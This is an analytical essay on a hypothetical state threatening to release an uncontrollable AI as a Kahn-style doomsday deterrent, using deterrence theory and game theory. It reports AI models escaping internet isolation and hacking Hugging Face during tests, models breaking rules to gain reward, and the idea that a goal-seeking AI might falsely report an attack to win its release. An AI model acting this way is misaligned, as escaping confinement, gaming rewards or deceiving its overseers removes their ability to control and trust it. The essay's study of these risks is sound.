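# Threatening to Release an Uncontrollable AI as a Doomsday-Machine Deterrent

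## The threat and the terms needed to judge it

An AI doomsday threat is a state's attempt to deter an attack by announcing that it would respond by releasing an artificial intelligence system that nobody could then control. A Cold War precursor is strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, an imagined device that automatically destroys all human life if an enemy crosses a stated line. No government is publicly known to have made or proposed the AI version, and no published study takes it as its main subject. Any judgement of it therefore has to draw on work on nuclear deterrence and research on AI systems that escape human control.

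The discussion uses an invented case in which a mid-sized state without nuclear weapons faces defeat by a much stronger neighbour, whose army is massing at the border. The weaker state keeps a very capable AI in a computing centre cut off from outside networks. Its president announces on television that if the neighbour's troops cross the border, engineers will connect the AI to the internet and leave it free to copy itself, and that nobody, including the president, will be able to call it back. In this report, the weaker state is called the holder and the stronger one the rival. Release means letting the AI run outside the systems that confine it, whether by order, automatically or by accident.

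### Why the rival might not believe it

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm if someone does it. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, Branislav Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to harm the opponent if they act against one's wishes, and notes that a threat leaves the threatener worse off only when it fails. Compellence means using a threat to make someone act or stop acting, as the president would have done by instead ordering the rival to hand back a lost province by Friday.

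In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence by who has to move first. The deterring side sets a tripwire and waits, indefinitely if necessary. The compelling side has to start something, set a deadline, and be able to bear what it started until the other side gives in. A blockade meets that condition, but a large bomb does not, because nobody believes the threat to throw it until it is in the air. Releasing the AI is like throwing the bomb in this respect, so the president's threat suits deterrence much better than compellence.

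Even a deterrent threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stops. The rival must therefore believe that the AI will stay confined as long as the rival keeps its troops home. If the rival's leaders think the AI will probably get out anyway, they have a reason to bomb the computing centre right away.

Credibility is the degree to which the rival believes that the holder would carry out the threat. Once the troops have crossed, the president's threat has already failed. Releasing the AI would not push the army back, and it would add a second disaster, possibly a worse one, to the invasion that the president's people are already suffering. Surrendering and fighting on by ordinary means both look better. The rival's analysts can work this out in advance and conclude that the president is bluffing. Schelling expected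 the same of extreme nuclear threats. He thought Soviet leaders would assume that the Americans would think again and find some way to give them "one more chance".

A threat can still be credible when carrying it out would harm the person making it. People stop trucks by stepping into busy streets against the lights, although the truck would come off better in a collision. Slantchev likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the person making it. Credibility depends on whether the opponent believes the threat would be carried out. Schelling's example is the bomb-maker in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks past the London police with his hand on the detonator of a bomb that would kill him and everyone nearby. The police leave him alone because they think he would set it off. Schelling doubted that a responsible government could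 cultivate such a character, and thought it would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity".

A threat's credibility also depends on what is at stake. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because too little was at stake for Americans, whereas a threat to defend their own territory is easier to believe. If the same is true of threats to release an AI, the president's threat is most believable when the holder's survival is in question, and hardly believable over a disputed fishing ground. A ruler who expects to die if defeated may also have less to lose from release than the population does, so the rival has to guess whose losses will influence the decision.

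The usual way to make a doubted threat believable is commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own option of backing down. Schelling argued that a state can put itself in a position where it cannot help reacting, or where not reacting would do it overwhelming harm. He allowed that this could be sane, because arranging things so that "we might have to blow up the world" could mean that "we would not have to", provided the other side understood the consequences and could control itself.

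Slantchev adds that the opponent must be able to see the step and that the threatener must be unable to reverse it. The first requirement is awkward to meet with an AI.

Satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is hard to count and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. The holder would have to prove that the system exists and is as dangerous as the president says, and the proof might also show the rival where to strike.

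### What "uncontrollable" has to mean

Here, an uncontrollable AI is a system that no government or company could reliably direct, correct or shut down once it was released. This is close to two official definitions of "loss of control" that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents together. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, describes systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

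Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the European wording, unlike the other, leaves room for recovery. The president needs the stricter version, because if specialists could recapture the AI within a month, the rival might decide to wait it out. If the holder secretly kept an off switch, it would have an ordinary weapon, and the rival could try to seize the switch or bargain for it.

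How much harm release would do depends on the kind of loss of control that follows. Stix and colleagues distinguish three kinds by their severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and costly but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They derived these categories from twelve scenarios in the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both measures, and they warn that the boundaries are inexact.

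Only the strict kind matches Kahn's doomsday machine. A limited disaster would frighten the rival less, but the rival could more easily believe that a desperate president would choose it.

Only some malfunctioning AI systems could serve as a doomsday machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes AI that only behaves unpredictably from AI that seeks power and resists correction, which is much harder to recover from. The AI may not need to be superintelligent. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous programs built for cyberattack could already pose a catastrophic risk because, unlike a tank, software can copy itself and keep attacking without fuel or ammunition.

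Present systems probably do not qualify. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI could not yet cause loss of control and that there was too little evidence to say when it might. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues could point to systems that knowingly broke rules to gain reward. This is a warning sign, but those systems are still far from an AI that nobody can stop.

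Releasing the AI would also end the bargaining. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who perceives threats and weighs consequences, and a self-preserving AI outside human control may not do either in a way governments could use. Surviving leaders in a nuclear war can at least agree to stop firing, but the president could not offer to recall the AI in exchange for a ceasefire.

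### Order, trigger and loosened hold

The president could make the threat in three forms, which differ in who or what decides.

In release by order, the engineers release the AI only when the president tells them to, so the president can still back down when the time comes to carry out the threat. Delegation might help a little. Slantchev notes that a government can give the decision to someone less tempted to back down, such as a military commander with a clear mission, but the opponent may not believe that the leader has really given up control.

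Under automatic release, sensors at the border or the loss of a signal from the capital would connect the AI without any human decision. If the rival can see the mechanism and believes that the holder cannot disarm it, doubts about the president's nerve no longer matter. Slantchev objects to automatic retaliation because a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event, and no person can then catch the mistake. The trigger also needs a line that a machine can recognise. Schelling described how an opponent can get around such lines by "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to provoke the response. The rival might begin with a blockade, then send a few drones, and never launch an invasion that would set off the sensors.

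With a loosened hold, the holder deliberately relaxes the AI's confinement as the crisis worsens, adding network connections or withdrawing guards, so that release becomes more likely without anyone choosing it. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI only the permissions its task requires; the president would be doing the reverse. Schelling called this kind of threat one that leaves something to chance, meaning a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. The threat is easier to believe because the president only has to be willing to risk catastrophe, not to choose it. It might even work for compellence, since the holder can tighten the hold again once the rival complies, if the AI has not already escaped.

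### Similar threats

In the president's threat, the AI itself is the weapon. This differs from using an AI to launch nuclear weapons, where the number of warheads limits the destruction. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic launch system, Perimeter, which an article in War on the Rocks treats as a precedent for automating nuclear decisions with AI. The motives in the two cases may still be alike. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

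Goldstein and Salib describe a nuclear threat that more closely resembles threatening to release an uncontrollable AI. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it is stored, rather than let an enemy destroy it, and rely on the resulting nuclear winter to harm everyone. Missile defence would not help, because the state would not need to launch any missiles. They present this as an extraordinarily dangerous measure that a state might adopt if it feared domination by an enemy with advanced AI.

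The threat also differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the offending project. Sabotage is meant to stop a dangerous AI, not release one. The two kinds of threat could still overlap. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states under such a regime may come to deter adversaries by turning their leading AIs against them, and so against large numbers of people, which would make badly misaligned systems more likely.

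If the president says nothing beforehand and releases the AI in revenge after the capital falls, the release deters nobody, because the rival had no warning. Slantchev's example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device and fails to tell the Americans. But a known appetite for revenge could make an announced threat more believable, because the president would have a reason to carry it out even without a strategic one.

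Dubber and Lazar come closest to describing this threat. They suggest that cyber agents could serve as a state's "cyber dead hand", retaliating without human input if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from cyberspace, and that this would attract smaller powers unable to afford a nuclear arsenal. But they treat loss of control as a danger that comes with the weapon, whereas the president would use loss of control as the threat. They also argue from incentives and cite no government that plans such a system.

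### Who bears the harm

Unlike a missile, a self-copying AI may have no target that its releaser can hold it to. Dubber and Lazar expect military cyber agents to be designed to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, on which civilians everywhere depend. The president's threat protects the holder's government, but carrying it out would harm the holder's own citizens, the rival's, and people in countries with no part in the quarrel. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* similarly argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would give even its allies cause for alarm, because they too would be threatened if it lost control of the AI. A Lowy Institute essay describes the same race as one in which the whole world shares the risk of extinction and only the winner takes the prize.

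Neutral states cannot escape that danger by staying neutral, and an accidental release would reach them even if the rival never attacked. Harm to them adds little to deterrence unless the rival cares about them. But the danger gives them a reason to interfere. They might press the rival to hold back, or they might help it disarm the holder before a crisis.

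## Kahn's doomsday machine compared with a releasable AI

Herman Kahn invented the doomsday machine to ask how much destruction a country should be prepared to risk for deterrence. Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He described the machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* and again in an essay for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Air Force Magazine later excerpted the book as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

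Kahn imagined that $10 billion would buy a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its owners bury it thousands of feet underground, out of reach of enemy weapons, and connect it to a computer that monitors hundreds of sensors around the United States. If the sensors detect five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer sets off the device without a human order, and nobody can override it.

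Kahn guessed that a well-funded project could produce such a machine, or something close to it, by 1970 for $10 billion to $100 billion. It would probably work by creating enormous amounts of radioactivity or by changing the climate, and a few very well-prepared groups might survive. He stressed that the weapons of 1960 were far less destructive. He also admitted that he was partly satirizing, among other things, the extreme form of "finite deterrence", the idea that a limited force able to devastate the enemy is all the protection a country needs.

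### Three kinds of deterrence and three machines

Kahn classified deterrence by the act it aims to prevent. Type I prevents an all-out attack on the deterring country. Type II uses the threat of strategic attack to prevent other extreme provocations, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Type III prevents lesser aggression by leading the aggressor to expect limited responses, military or otherwise, that would make the aggression unprofitable. The president's threat is an attempt at Type I deterrence.

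The Doomsday Machine proper was also a Type I deterrent. Kahn called it the "ideal" one, barring coding errors, because if the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered an attack, he would die along with his people. Kahn noted that most deterrents kill populations but spare the decision makers. Releasing an AI would not guarantee the attacking leader's death, since nobody can say in advance whom it would harm.

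For the other two types, Kahn imagined a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer monitors world affairs and destroys the world if the Soviets commit any act on a detailed list, the "Soviet Criminal Code". Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and the two codes would conflict at once, since the first paragraph of each would presumably forbid the other side to have a machine. Even if only one side had a machine, no list could cover every provocation unambiguously, and the first disagreement over its meaning would kill everyone.

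The holder could drift into this position if it tried to stop salami tactics by adding blockades and drones to its list of forbidden acts. Each addition would make the threat less credible and give the two sides something new to misread.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's who helped draft American nuclear war plans, disputes one step in this story. He argues in *Omnicide* that one country's doomsday machine gives its enemy no tangible reason to acquire another, and that having two on alert is far more dangerous than having one. This seems true of AI as well. If a single release would endanger everybody, a matching threat from the rival would add little fear but create a second place where things could go wrong. But Kahn was predicting what frightened governments would do, and they might build a second machine anyway.

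Kahn's remaining device was the Homicide Pact Machine, which he called the Suicide Pact Machine in Daedalus. Each side is ready to destroy the other, neither builds defences for its people, and both populations are killed automatically if deterrence fails. Kahn thought that humanitarians and neutral countries would prefer this to a doomsday machine, and that officials would at least avoid the "bizarre" prospect of being killed by their own equipment. He still considered it dangerous, and he worried that NATO had half-intentionally adopted something like it. A releasable AI lacks even the pact machine's advantages, because it could harm neutral countries and the holder's own people.

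### The six tests

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His doomsday machine beat every real weapon on the first five criteria, but he rejected it because it was not controllable. A releasable AI does worse than the machine on most of the six. Its one likely advantage is lower cost, which applies only to a state that already has the AI or can steal it.

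| Test | Kahn's bomb | Releasable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes: it kills almost everyone | Partly: the harm could be small or total |
| Inexorable | Yes: buried, simple and automatic | Doubtful: easy to attack before release, perhaps very hard to stop afterwards |
| Persuasive | Yes: anyone can understand it | Weak: outsiders cannot easily check what it would do |
| Cheap | Yes, by the standard of military budgets | Expensive to develop, cheap to turn into a threat |
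| Not accident-prone | Better than missiles and bombers, but still not good enough | No: the system itself may find a way out |
| Controllable | No | No: a leader may control the order, but nobody controls what follows |

Kahn's machine is frightening because everyone knows what it does, whereas releasing an AI might cause anything from a few weeks of network disruption to human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, wrote in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent. His team doubted that such figures were much use for policy, and instead studied whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. A rival couldn't use either approach to predict what a particular AI would do if the president released it.

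Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reported warnings from several researchers at the AI company Anthropic that rogue AI could destroy humanity. The rival's leaders would therefore find expert support for both fear and doubt. Doubt may not ruin the threat. In a passage from his book that Wohlstetter (2010) reproduces in *Herman Kahn*, Kahn suggests that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage, although the certainty of a small punishment might work better on a criminal.

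Kahn used "inexorable" to mean that nothing would stop the device once the enemy had crossed the line. An attacker could hardly destroy it in time, because the electromagnetic signal that set it off would travel faster than the shock wave from a bomb. The device was simple enough that people could believe it would work amid the wreckage of a nuclear attack. And because it was automatic, no official could hold it back out of humanity or under enemy threats.

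The holder's AI is easiest to stop just before its release. It sits in a computing centre that needs electricity and cooling, and releasing it requires a connection to the outside world. The rival could bomb the building or cut the cables. If the president has not automated the decision, the rival can also hope that the president or the engineers will refuse at the last moment.

Once the AI is out, the rival's position could be much worse. Axios notes that powerful AI runs across many machines, so there is no single off switch, and that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Companies are building tools to stop AI in an emergency, but these mostly work on systems the company still hosts. One product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, blocks the passwords and permissions an AI agent needs. It would do little against a copy running on a stranger's server.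 Vox points out that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three drastic measures of this kind: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. According to a press summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study found none of them reliable and warned that they could cause catastrophic damage or even provoke nuclear retaliation. These findings make the president's threat more plausible, but it still falls well short of Kahn's standard, because an unreliable defence sometimes works and a government facing an AI takeover of the planet might accept damage that it would refuse in any other emergency.

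Better defences could also weaken the threat over time. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If every advanced chip had such a lock, an escaped AI might have no hardware to run on. But the locks would have to withstand sophisticated attacks, and the countries with access to the chips would have to cooperate, which a state planning to make a release threat would have a strong reason not to do.

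Kahn thought that even the most simple-minded person would grasp what his machine could do. The president has a harder case to make, because outsiders struggle to assess an AI. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the surprise over cheap Chinese models from companies such as DeepSeek, and notes that a secret Soviet nuclear test was much easier to detect. The president also cannot stage the equivalent of a test explosion, because a demonstration inside the computing centre would show only what the AI does in confinement, and any demonstration outside would mean releasing it.

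Kahn's machine would have been cheap relative to Cold War budgets. The physicist Edward Teller, writing in the same issue of Daedalus, put annual American military spending at $40 billion. The machine would have cost about three months of that spending at Kahn's lower figure and two and a half years of it at his upper one. Time magazine reported that the physicist W. H. Clark thought near-doomsday bombs were already simple and inexpensive enough to build.

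Developing a leading AI costs money on a similar scale. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* mentions a $100 billion computer under discussion between Microsoft and OpenAI, and clusters at $4 billion each. Few mid-sized states could pay for the $100 billion computer, but they might not need to, because companies and governments buy such computers for other reasons, and once the AI exists, threatening to release it costs almost nothing extra. A poorer state might steal an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, already treats the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, as something the United States should try to deter other governments from attempting. Such shortcuts help less with nuclear weapons. The forum post *AI and Cheap Weapons* observes that even with free expert advice, a bomb-maker would still have to pay for the physical work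 of enriching uranium and large-scale manufacturing.

Kahn argued that a simple machine has few buttons, so engineers could see where accidents might arise and guard against them more easily than with submarines, missiles and bombers scattered around the world. He still judged that the remaining chance of an accident would be too high to accept.

An AI's release isn't limited to a short list of triggers, because the AI may look for ways out that its keepers have missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during security tests in July 2026, models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*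 (2026).

Everyone would notice if Kahn's machine exploded, but a president might keep threatening to release an AI without knowing that it had already escaped. OpenAI learned that its agents had hacked Hugging Face only a week after the breach, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why control decided the matter

Kahn objected to his own machine because a failure of deterrence would kill too many people, and kill them too automatically. Putting a human in charge of the trigger would not have satisfied him. He did not believe that NATO or the United States, or possibly even the Soviet Union, would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

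Kahn also asked how many deaths a country would accept if its deterrent failed. He thought the United States and NATO had reluctantly come to live with the possibility of one or two hundred million. He expected them to hesitate over a weapon that made war less likely but raised the possible deaths to one or two billion, and to seriously consider a less effective deterrent whose failure would be less terrible. Their hesitation would be justified, because a weapon that halves the chance of war but multiplies the deaths by ten makes the expected number of deaths five times as high.

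Releasing an AI by order meets part of this objection, because somebody can still decide against it. A limited disaster would meet another part, because fewer people would die. But the holder cannot promise either outcome. Once the AI is loose, the holder can't choose to stop at a limited disaster, and unlike the bomb, the AI may go on doing damage for years.

Kahn also thought that a deterrent should not look too dangerous to neutral countries or to the enemy. In the passages that Wohlstetter collects, he warns against threatening neutral countries with near annihilation over someone else's quarrel, since their people "feel it is their world". He also warns against making an enemy so anxious that it would rather face a terrible end than keep living in fear. An accident-prone AI could make the rival that anxious.

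### Who would want such a machine

Kahn doubted that either superpower would ever buy a doomsday machine. Such an expensive project would face close scrutiny of its budget and its workings, and he was sure it would not survive. He had once hesitated to discuss the idea in case an overenthusiastic colonel issued a formal requirement for it, but after two years of briefings he had stopped worrying. Senior officers thought the machine looked unprofessional, and senior civilians liked it even less. It appealed only to some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who focused solely on making deterrence as effective as possible. He believed most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than build one.

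Apart from moral and political objections, and officials' dislike of a device aimed at their own people, Kahn's main explanation for the superpowers not building a doomsday machine was that both were "status quo powers". The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union also had much and expected to get more without running excessive risks. Kahn thought the most important question in the long run, meaning one to three decades, might be whether a determined state dissatisfied with the status quo would build one.

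The state Kahn had in mind might resemble the Germany of 1933, rich and skilled enough to have advanced weapons and "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". It might instead have a large economy but a poor population, and behave like a desperate claimant on the world's resources. China was his leading example.

These examples are weaker than they look. Kahn conceded in a note that his picture of Germany was extreme, since "responsible" elements had restrained Hitler for most of 1933 to 1944 and many of Hitler's gambles were hedged. Wohlstetter, writing fifty years later, judged that China had turned out better than Kahn feared and that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fitted the description perfectly, but he offers no evidence that any of them wanted a doomsday machine. No government announced one during Kahn's three decades.

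The holder of the AI may not be a dissatisfied state. In the hypothetical case, it only wants to keep its territory, and it may have been content until the rival's army gathered at the border. Kahn's distinction describes a country's long-term outlook, but an invasion can make a contented government desperate within days.

### A shield for aggression

Kahn thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a dissatisfied state would simply threaten to destroy the world unless it got its way. He expected it to use the machine as protection from attack. It could then be as aggressive as it liked towards its neighbours and punish anyone who interfered, perhaps by destroying two or three of their cities. The interfering country might be able to reply in kind without setting off the machine, but Kahn doubted that this would be politically possible. He thought that trading two or three American cities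 for the same number of Chinese ones would be political suicide for the party in power in Washington, but only a serious inconvenience to the Chinese government.

A president could use an AI in the same way. After seizing a disputed province, the president might threaten to release the AI if the rival counter-attacked across the old border. The threat would protect the homeland, where the rival is most likely to believe it, while the fighting went on elsewhere. But a state without nuclear weapons has no equivalent of Kahn's city-destroying punishment. The rival could retake the province, stop at the old border and leave the president to decide whether to cause a global catastrophe over the loss.

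A doomsday threat could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Kahn thought the West would probably take desperate measures rather than give in to Soviet blackmail based on a doomsday machine, even if the Soviets had only threatened to build one.

In Kahn's most inventive example, a blackmailing state starts to cool the Earth by five degrees a year, using a process that only it can reverse. A doomsday machine protects the state from attack in the meantime. The state proves its resolve without committing suicide, and the other nations can end their suffering by giving in.

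An uncontrollable AI can't be used like this, because the holder couldn't reverse the harm. If the president used an AI that was still under control to carry out worsening cyberattacks, that would be ordinary coercion with a modern tool. Relaxing the AI's confinement in stages comes closer to Kahn's example, but the risk of disaster would grow from week to week, rather than the harm itself. The rival would have to accept without proof that the risk was growing, whereas anyone could measure the temperature in Kahn's example.

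### A machine that already exists

Kahn could easily imagine a crisis in which even a contented country desperately wished it had a doomsday machine. He was reassured that designing and building one would take so long that the crisis would be over before the project got under way. He also thought countries were less likely to buy a standby device, ready to be connected at the last moment, than one always switched on.

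This is reassuring only if the device has no other use. Kahn (1962) observed in *Some Problems in the Near Future* that almost all the components of nuclear weapons have peaceful "relatives" and might become generally available, so that only a few special parts would need to be made to order. This is true of AI to a much greater degree. A state might build or buy a very capable system to design drugs or manage an electricity grid. Turning it into a doomsday threat could require little more than connecting it to an outside network and announcing the threat.

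An AI built for medical research would avoid the scrutiny that Kahn relied on. His doomsday machine had to appear in a budget as a machine designed to kill everyone. The AI would be approved as medical research, and no committee would have to approve its later use as a deterrent.

Kahn did not believe that any nation would build a doomsday machine inadvertently, because the task was so difficult and public discussion had drawn attention to the danger. Ellsberg argues that the United States and Russia each acquired one without setting out to. Their machines consist of missiles, warning systems, war plans and trained crews rather than a buried bomb. The most lethal effect would be nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, ruin harvests around the world and starve nearly everyone. The planners of 1960 did not foresee this, and scientists published the first papers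 on it only in 1983. If Ellsberg is right, the planners had an approximate doomsday machine for two decades before they knew it. The builders of a powerful AI could make the same mistake, or the opposite one of believing they have a doomsday machine when they do not.

Kahn's argument about time still has some force. A useful AI is not necessarily uncontrollable, since its developers will probably have trained it to accept correction. Engineers trying to undo that training during a crisis would have no safe way to test the result. A last-minute machine may be quick to assemble, but the rival might dismiss a threat that nobody had heard of a week earlier as improvisation, and convincing it otherwise could take longer than the crisis allows.

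### Copies, thieves and false accusations

Kahn's bomb stays where its owners bury it, but an AI is a collection of files, so the holder could store copies in several cities or abroad. This would partly make up for the computing centre's vulnerability, because one air raid would no longer disarm the holder. However, each copy would still need powerful computers to run.

A releasable AI would also make disarmament very hard to verify. Kahn argued in his book that no treaty could enforce a total ban on nuclear weapons, because a state could easily hide large numbers of bombs. Hard drives containing the AI would be even easier to hide. If the president agreed to give up the AI in return for a peace treaty, the rival could never be sure that every copy was gone.

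Copies can also help the rival, whose engineers could study a stolen one, prepare defences against it and perhaps discover that the president had exaggerated. But each copy adds to the risk that a thief or a careless custodian will release the AI, regardless of what the president decides.

An announced threat also makes the holder the obvious suspect whenever an AI gets out of control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. If the president had announced such a threat on television a month earlier, many people would have assumed the United States was to blame.

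Kahn wrote in 1962 that, in a world with many nuclear powers, a third party might run less risk in launching an anonymous attack if another country was the obvious suspect. He also suggested that a large power might fake a missile launch by a small one as an excuse to disarm it by force. Either trick might be easier with software. A rival of the AI's holder could stage a minor outbreak, blame it on the holder and bomb the holder's computing centre with international approval.

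### An AI with aims of its own

Unlike Kahn's bomb, a capable AI that pursues goals could have reason to seek release whatever the rival did, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers and nobody standing by to switch the system off. OpenAI described its models' actions in the July incident as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident showed that a system can break out of confinement against its keepers' instructions, although it did not involve a plan to escape for good. A breakout would undo the president's assurance to the rival.

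The danger grows if the AI helps judge whether the rival has crossed that line, for example by interpreting satellite images or advising the president during the crisis. If the AI would be better off released than contained, it gains as much from a convincing false report of an attack as from a real one. Kahn's sensors could malfunction, but they had no preference about what they reported. A cautious holder would keep the AI well away from the warning system, but would then have to do without its most capable analyst when there was least time to decide.

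An AI's aims could also make release less harmful than the president says. It might hide, take over computers without hurting many people, or cooperate with the rival against the government that tried to use it as a weapon. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a forum post, points out that today's AI runs on data centres and power grids that people maintain, so it would eventually stop working if humanity vanished. A system that understood this and sought to preserve itself would have a reason to keep at least some people alive. But that reason would disappear once robots could do the maintenance, and it would not prevent an AI from doing enormous damage short of extinction.

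The president is therefore threatening the rival with the future choices of an AI whose aims neither side can be sure of. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes a self-directed AI as a blind spot in security doctrines written with human enemies in mind. An enemy facing Kahn's machine had only to work out whether it would go off, but the rival and the president also have to guess what the AI would do after its release.

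## Game theory: how a threat nobody wants to carry out can still deter

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its standard examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver hopes the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

The president and the rival's leaders face a similar contest. The rival wants to invade without triggering a release, the president wants to prevent the invasion, and a global catastrophe is probably the worst outcome for both. Unlike the drivers, they take turns. The rival first decides whether to cross the border, and the president then decides whether to release the AI. If the rival's leaders expect the president to back down at that point, they will invade.

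### Committing first

A driver can win at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. Slantchev shows why with a numerical example. A side that escalates while the other backs down scores 1, and the side that backs down scores −1. Both score 0 if neither escalates and −5 if both do. When neither side can see what the other is about to do, the most reasonable result, in his view, is that each escalates one time in five. Disaster then happens in 4% of crises, and each side scores −0.2 on average. But if one side first gives up its option to back down, the other can only back down and score −1 or escalate and score −5, so it backs down and the committed side scores 1.

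Commitment can also leave the last dangerous move to the opponent. In Slantchev's simplified account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, both superpowers would have fought if they had to, and the American blockade worked because it left the Soviets to decide whether to start the fighting. An automatic trigger would let the president leave the last move to the rival, whose soldiers would set off the AI's release by crossing the border.

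If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Slantchev warns that each side wants to commit first, and that in the rush both may bind themselves before either notices. He points to 1914, when Russia and Germany had mobilisation plans so hard to reverse that each government feared waiting. If the rival's leaders had already staked their rule on the invasion, the president's trigger would turn a lost war into a global catastrophe.

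### Threatening a risk

Slantchev explains the alternative with a modified game of chess. Under a new rule, both players suffer a disaster worse than losing if one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the middle of the board. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the opponent would cause the disaster by following. The opponent can threaten to follow anyway, but nobody will believe it. A president who threatens to order the AI's release is in the opponent's position, because the rival has already acted and the president would have to cause the disaster.

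Suppose instead that a referee rolls a die on every turn while both pieces are across, and disaster strikes only on a six. Now a player might well follow, because the danger on any one turn is bearable. The other player has to decide how many rolls to risk. After four rolls, the chance that disaster has struck is slightly more than half.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) sets out the theory of the threat that leaves something to chance. Normally, someone making a threat has to say that he will act. If he says only that he may, he admits that he still has a choice, and his opponent will guess that he would rather not act. A threat that leaves something to chance avoids this problem because it has, in Schelling's words, an element of "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty can come from accidents, third parties, or faults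 in a government's decision-making.

Schelling compared brinkmanship to two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff, an example that *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) retells. Neither climber can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But either can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel. The ground might give way at any moment, and the climber less willing to bear that danger gives in first. A president who connects the AI to one more network each day similarly raises the risk to both sides.

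Schelling observed that to make this kind of threat, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that events will stay under control. It can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. The president would have to actually open connections or send guards home, and the rival would have to notice.

If the rival ignores the threat, the president is much better off having threatened a risk than a certainty. In Schelling's example, someone who threatens certain war and misjudges the enemy must either start the war or lose face. If he threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war instead, he can carry out the threat and will probably avoid war. Escaping war once doesn't discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette gives a person no reason to think the next will be safer.

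The president would have to bear some of the risk from the start. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up, and once it does, they may crash before he can comply. The danger therefore has to be small enough for the driver to tolerate for a while. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no threat to make.

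Loosening an AI's confinement might work more like the second car. Ten minor relaxations might make no difference, and the eleventh might let the AI out. Engineers who did not know which step would release it could not tell the president how much risk each one added. They might therefore create no risk, or far more than the president intended.

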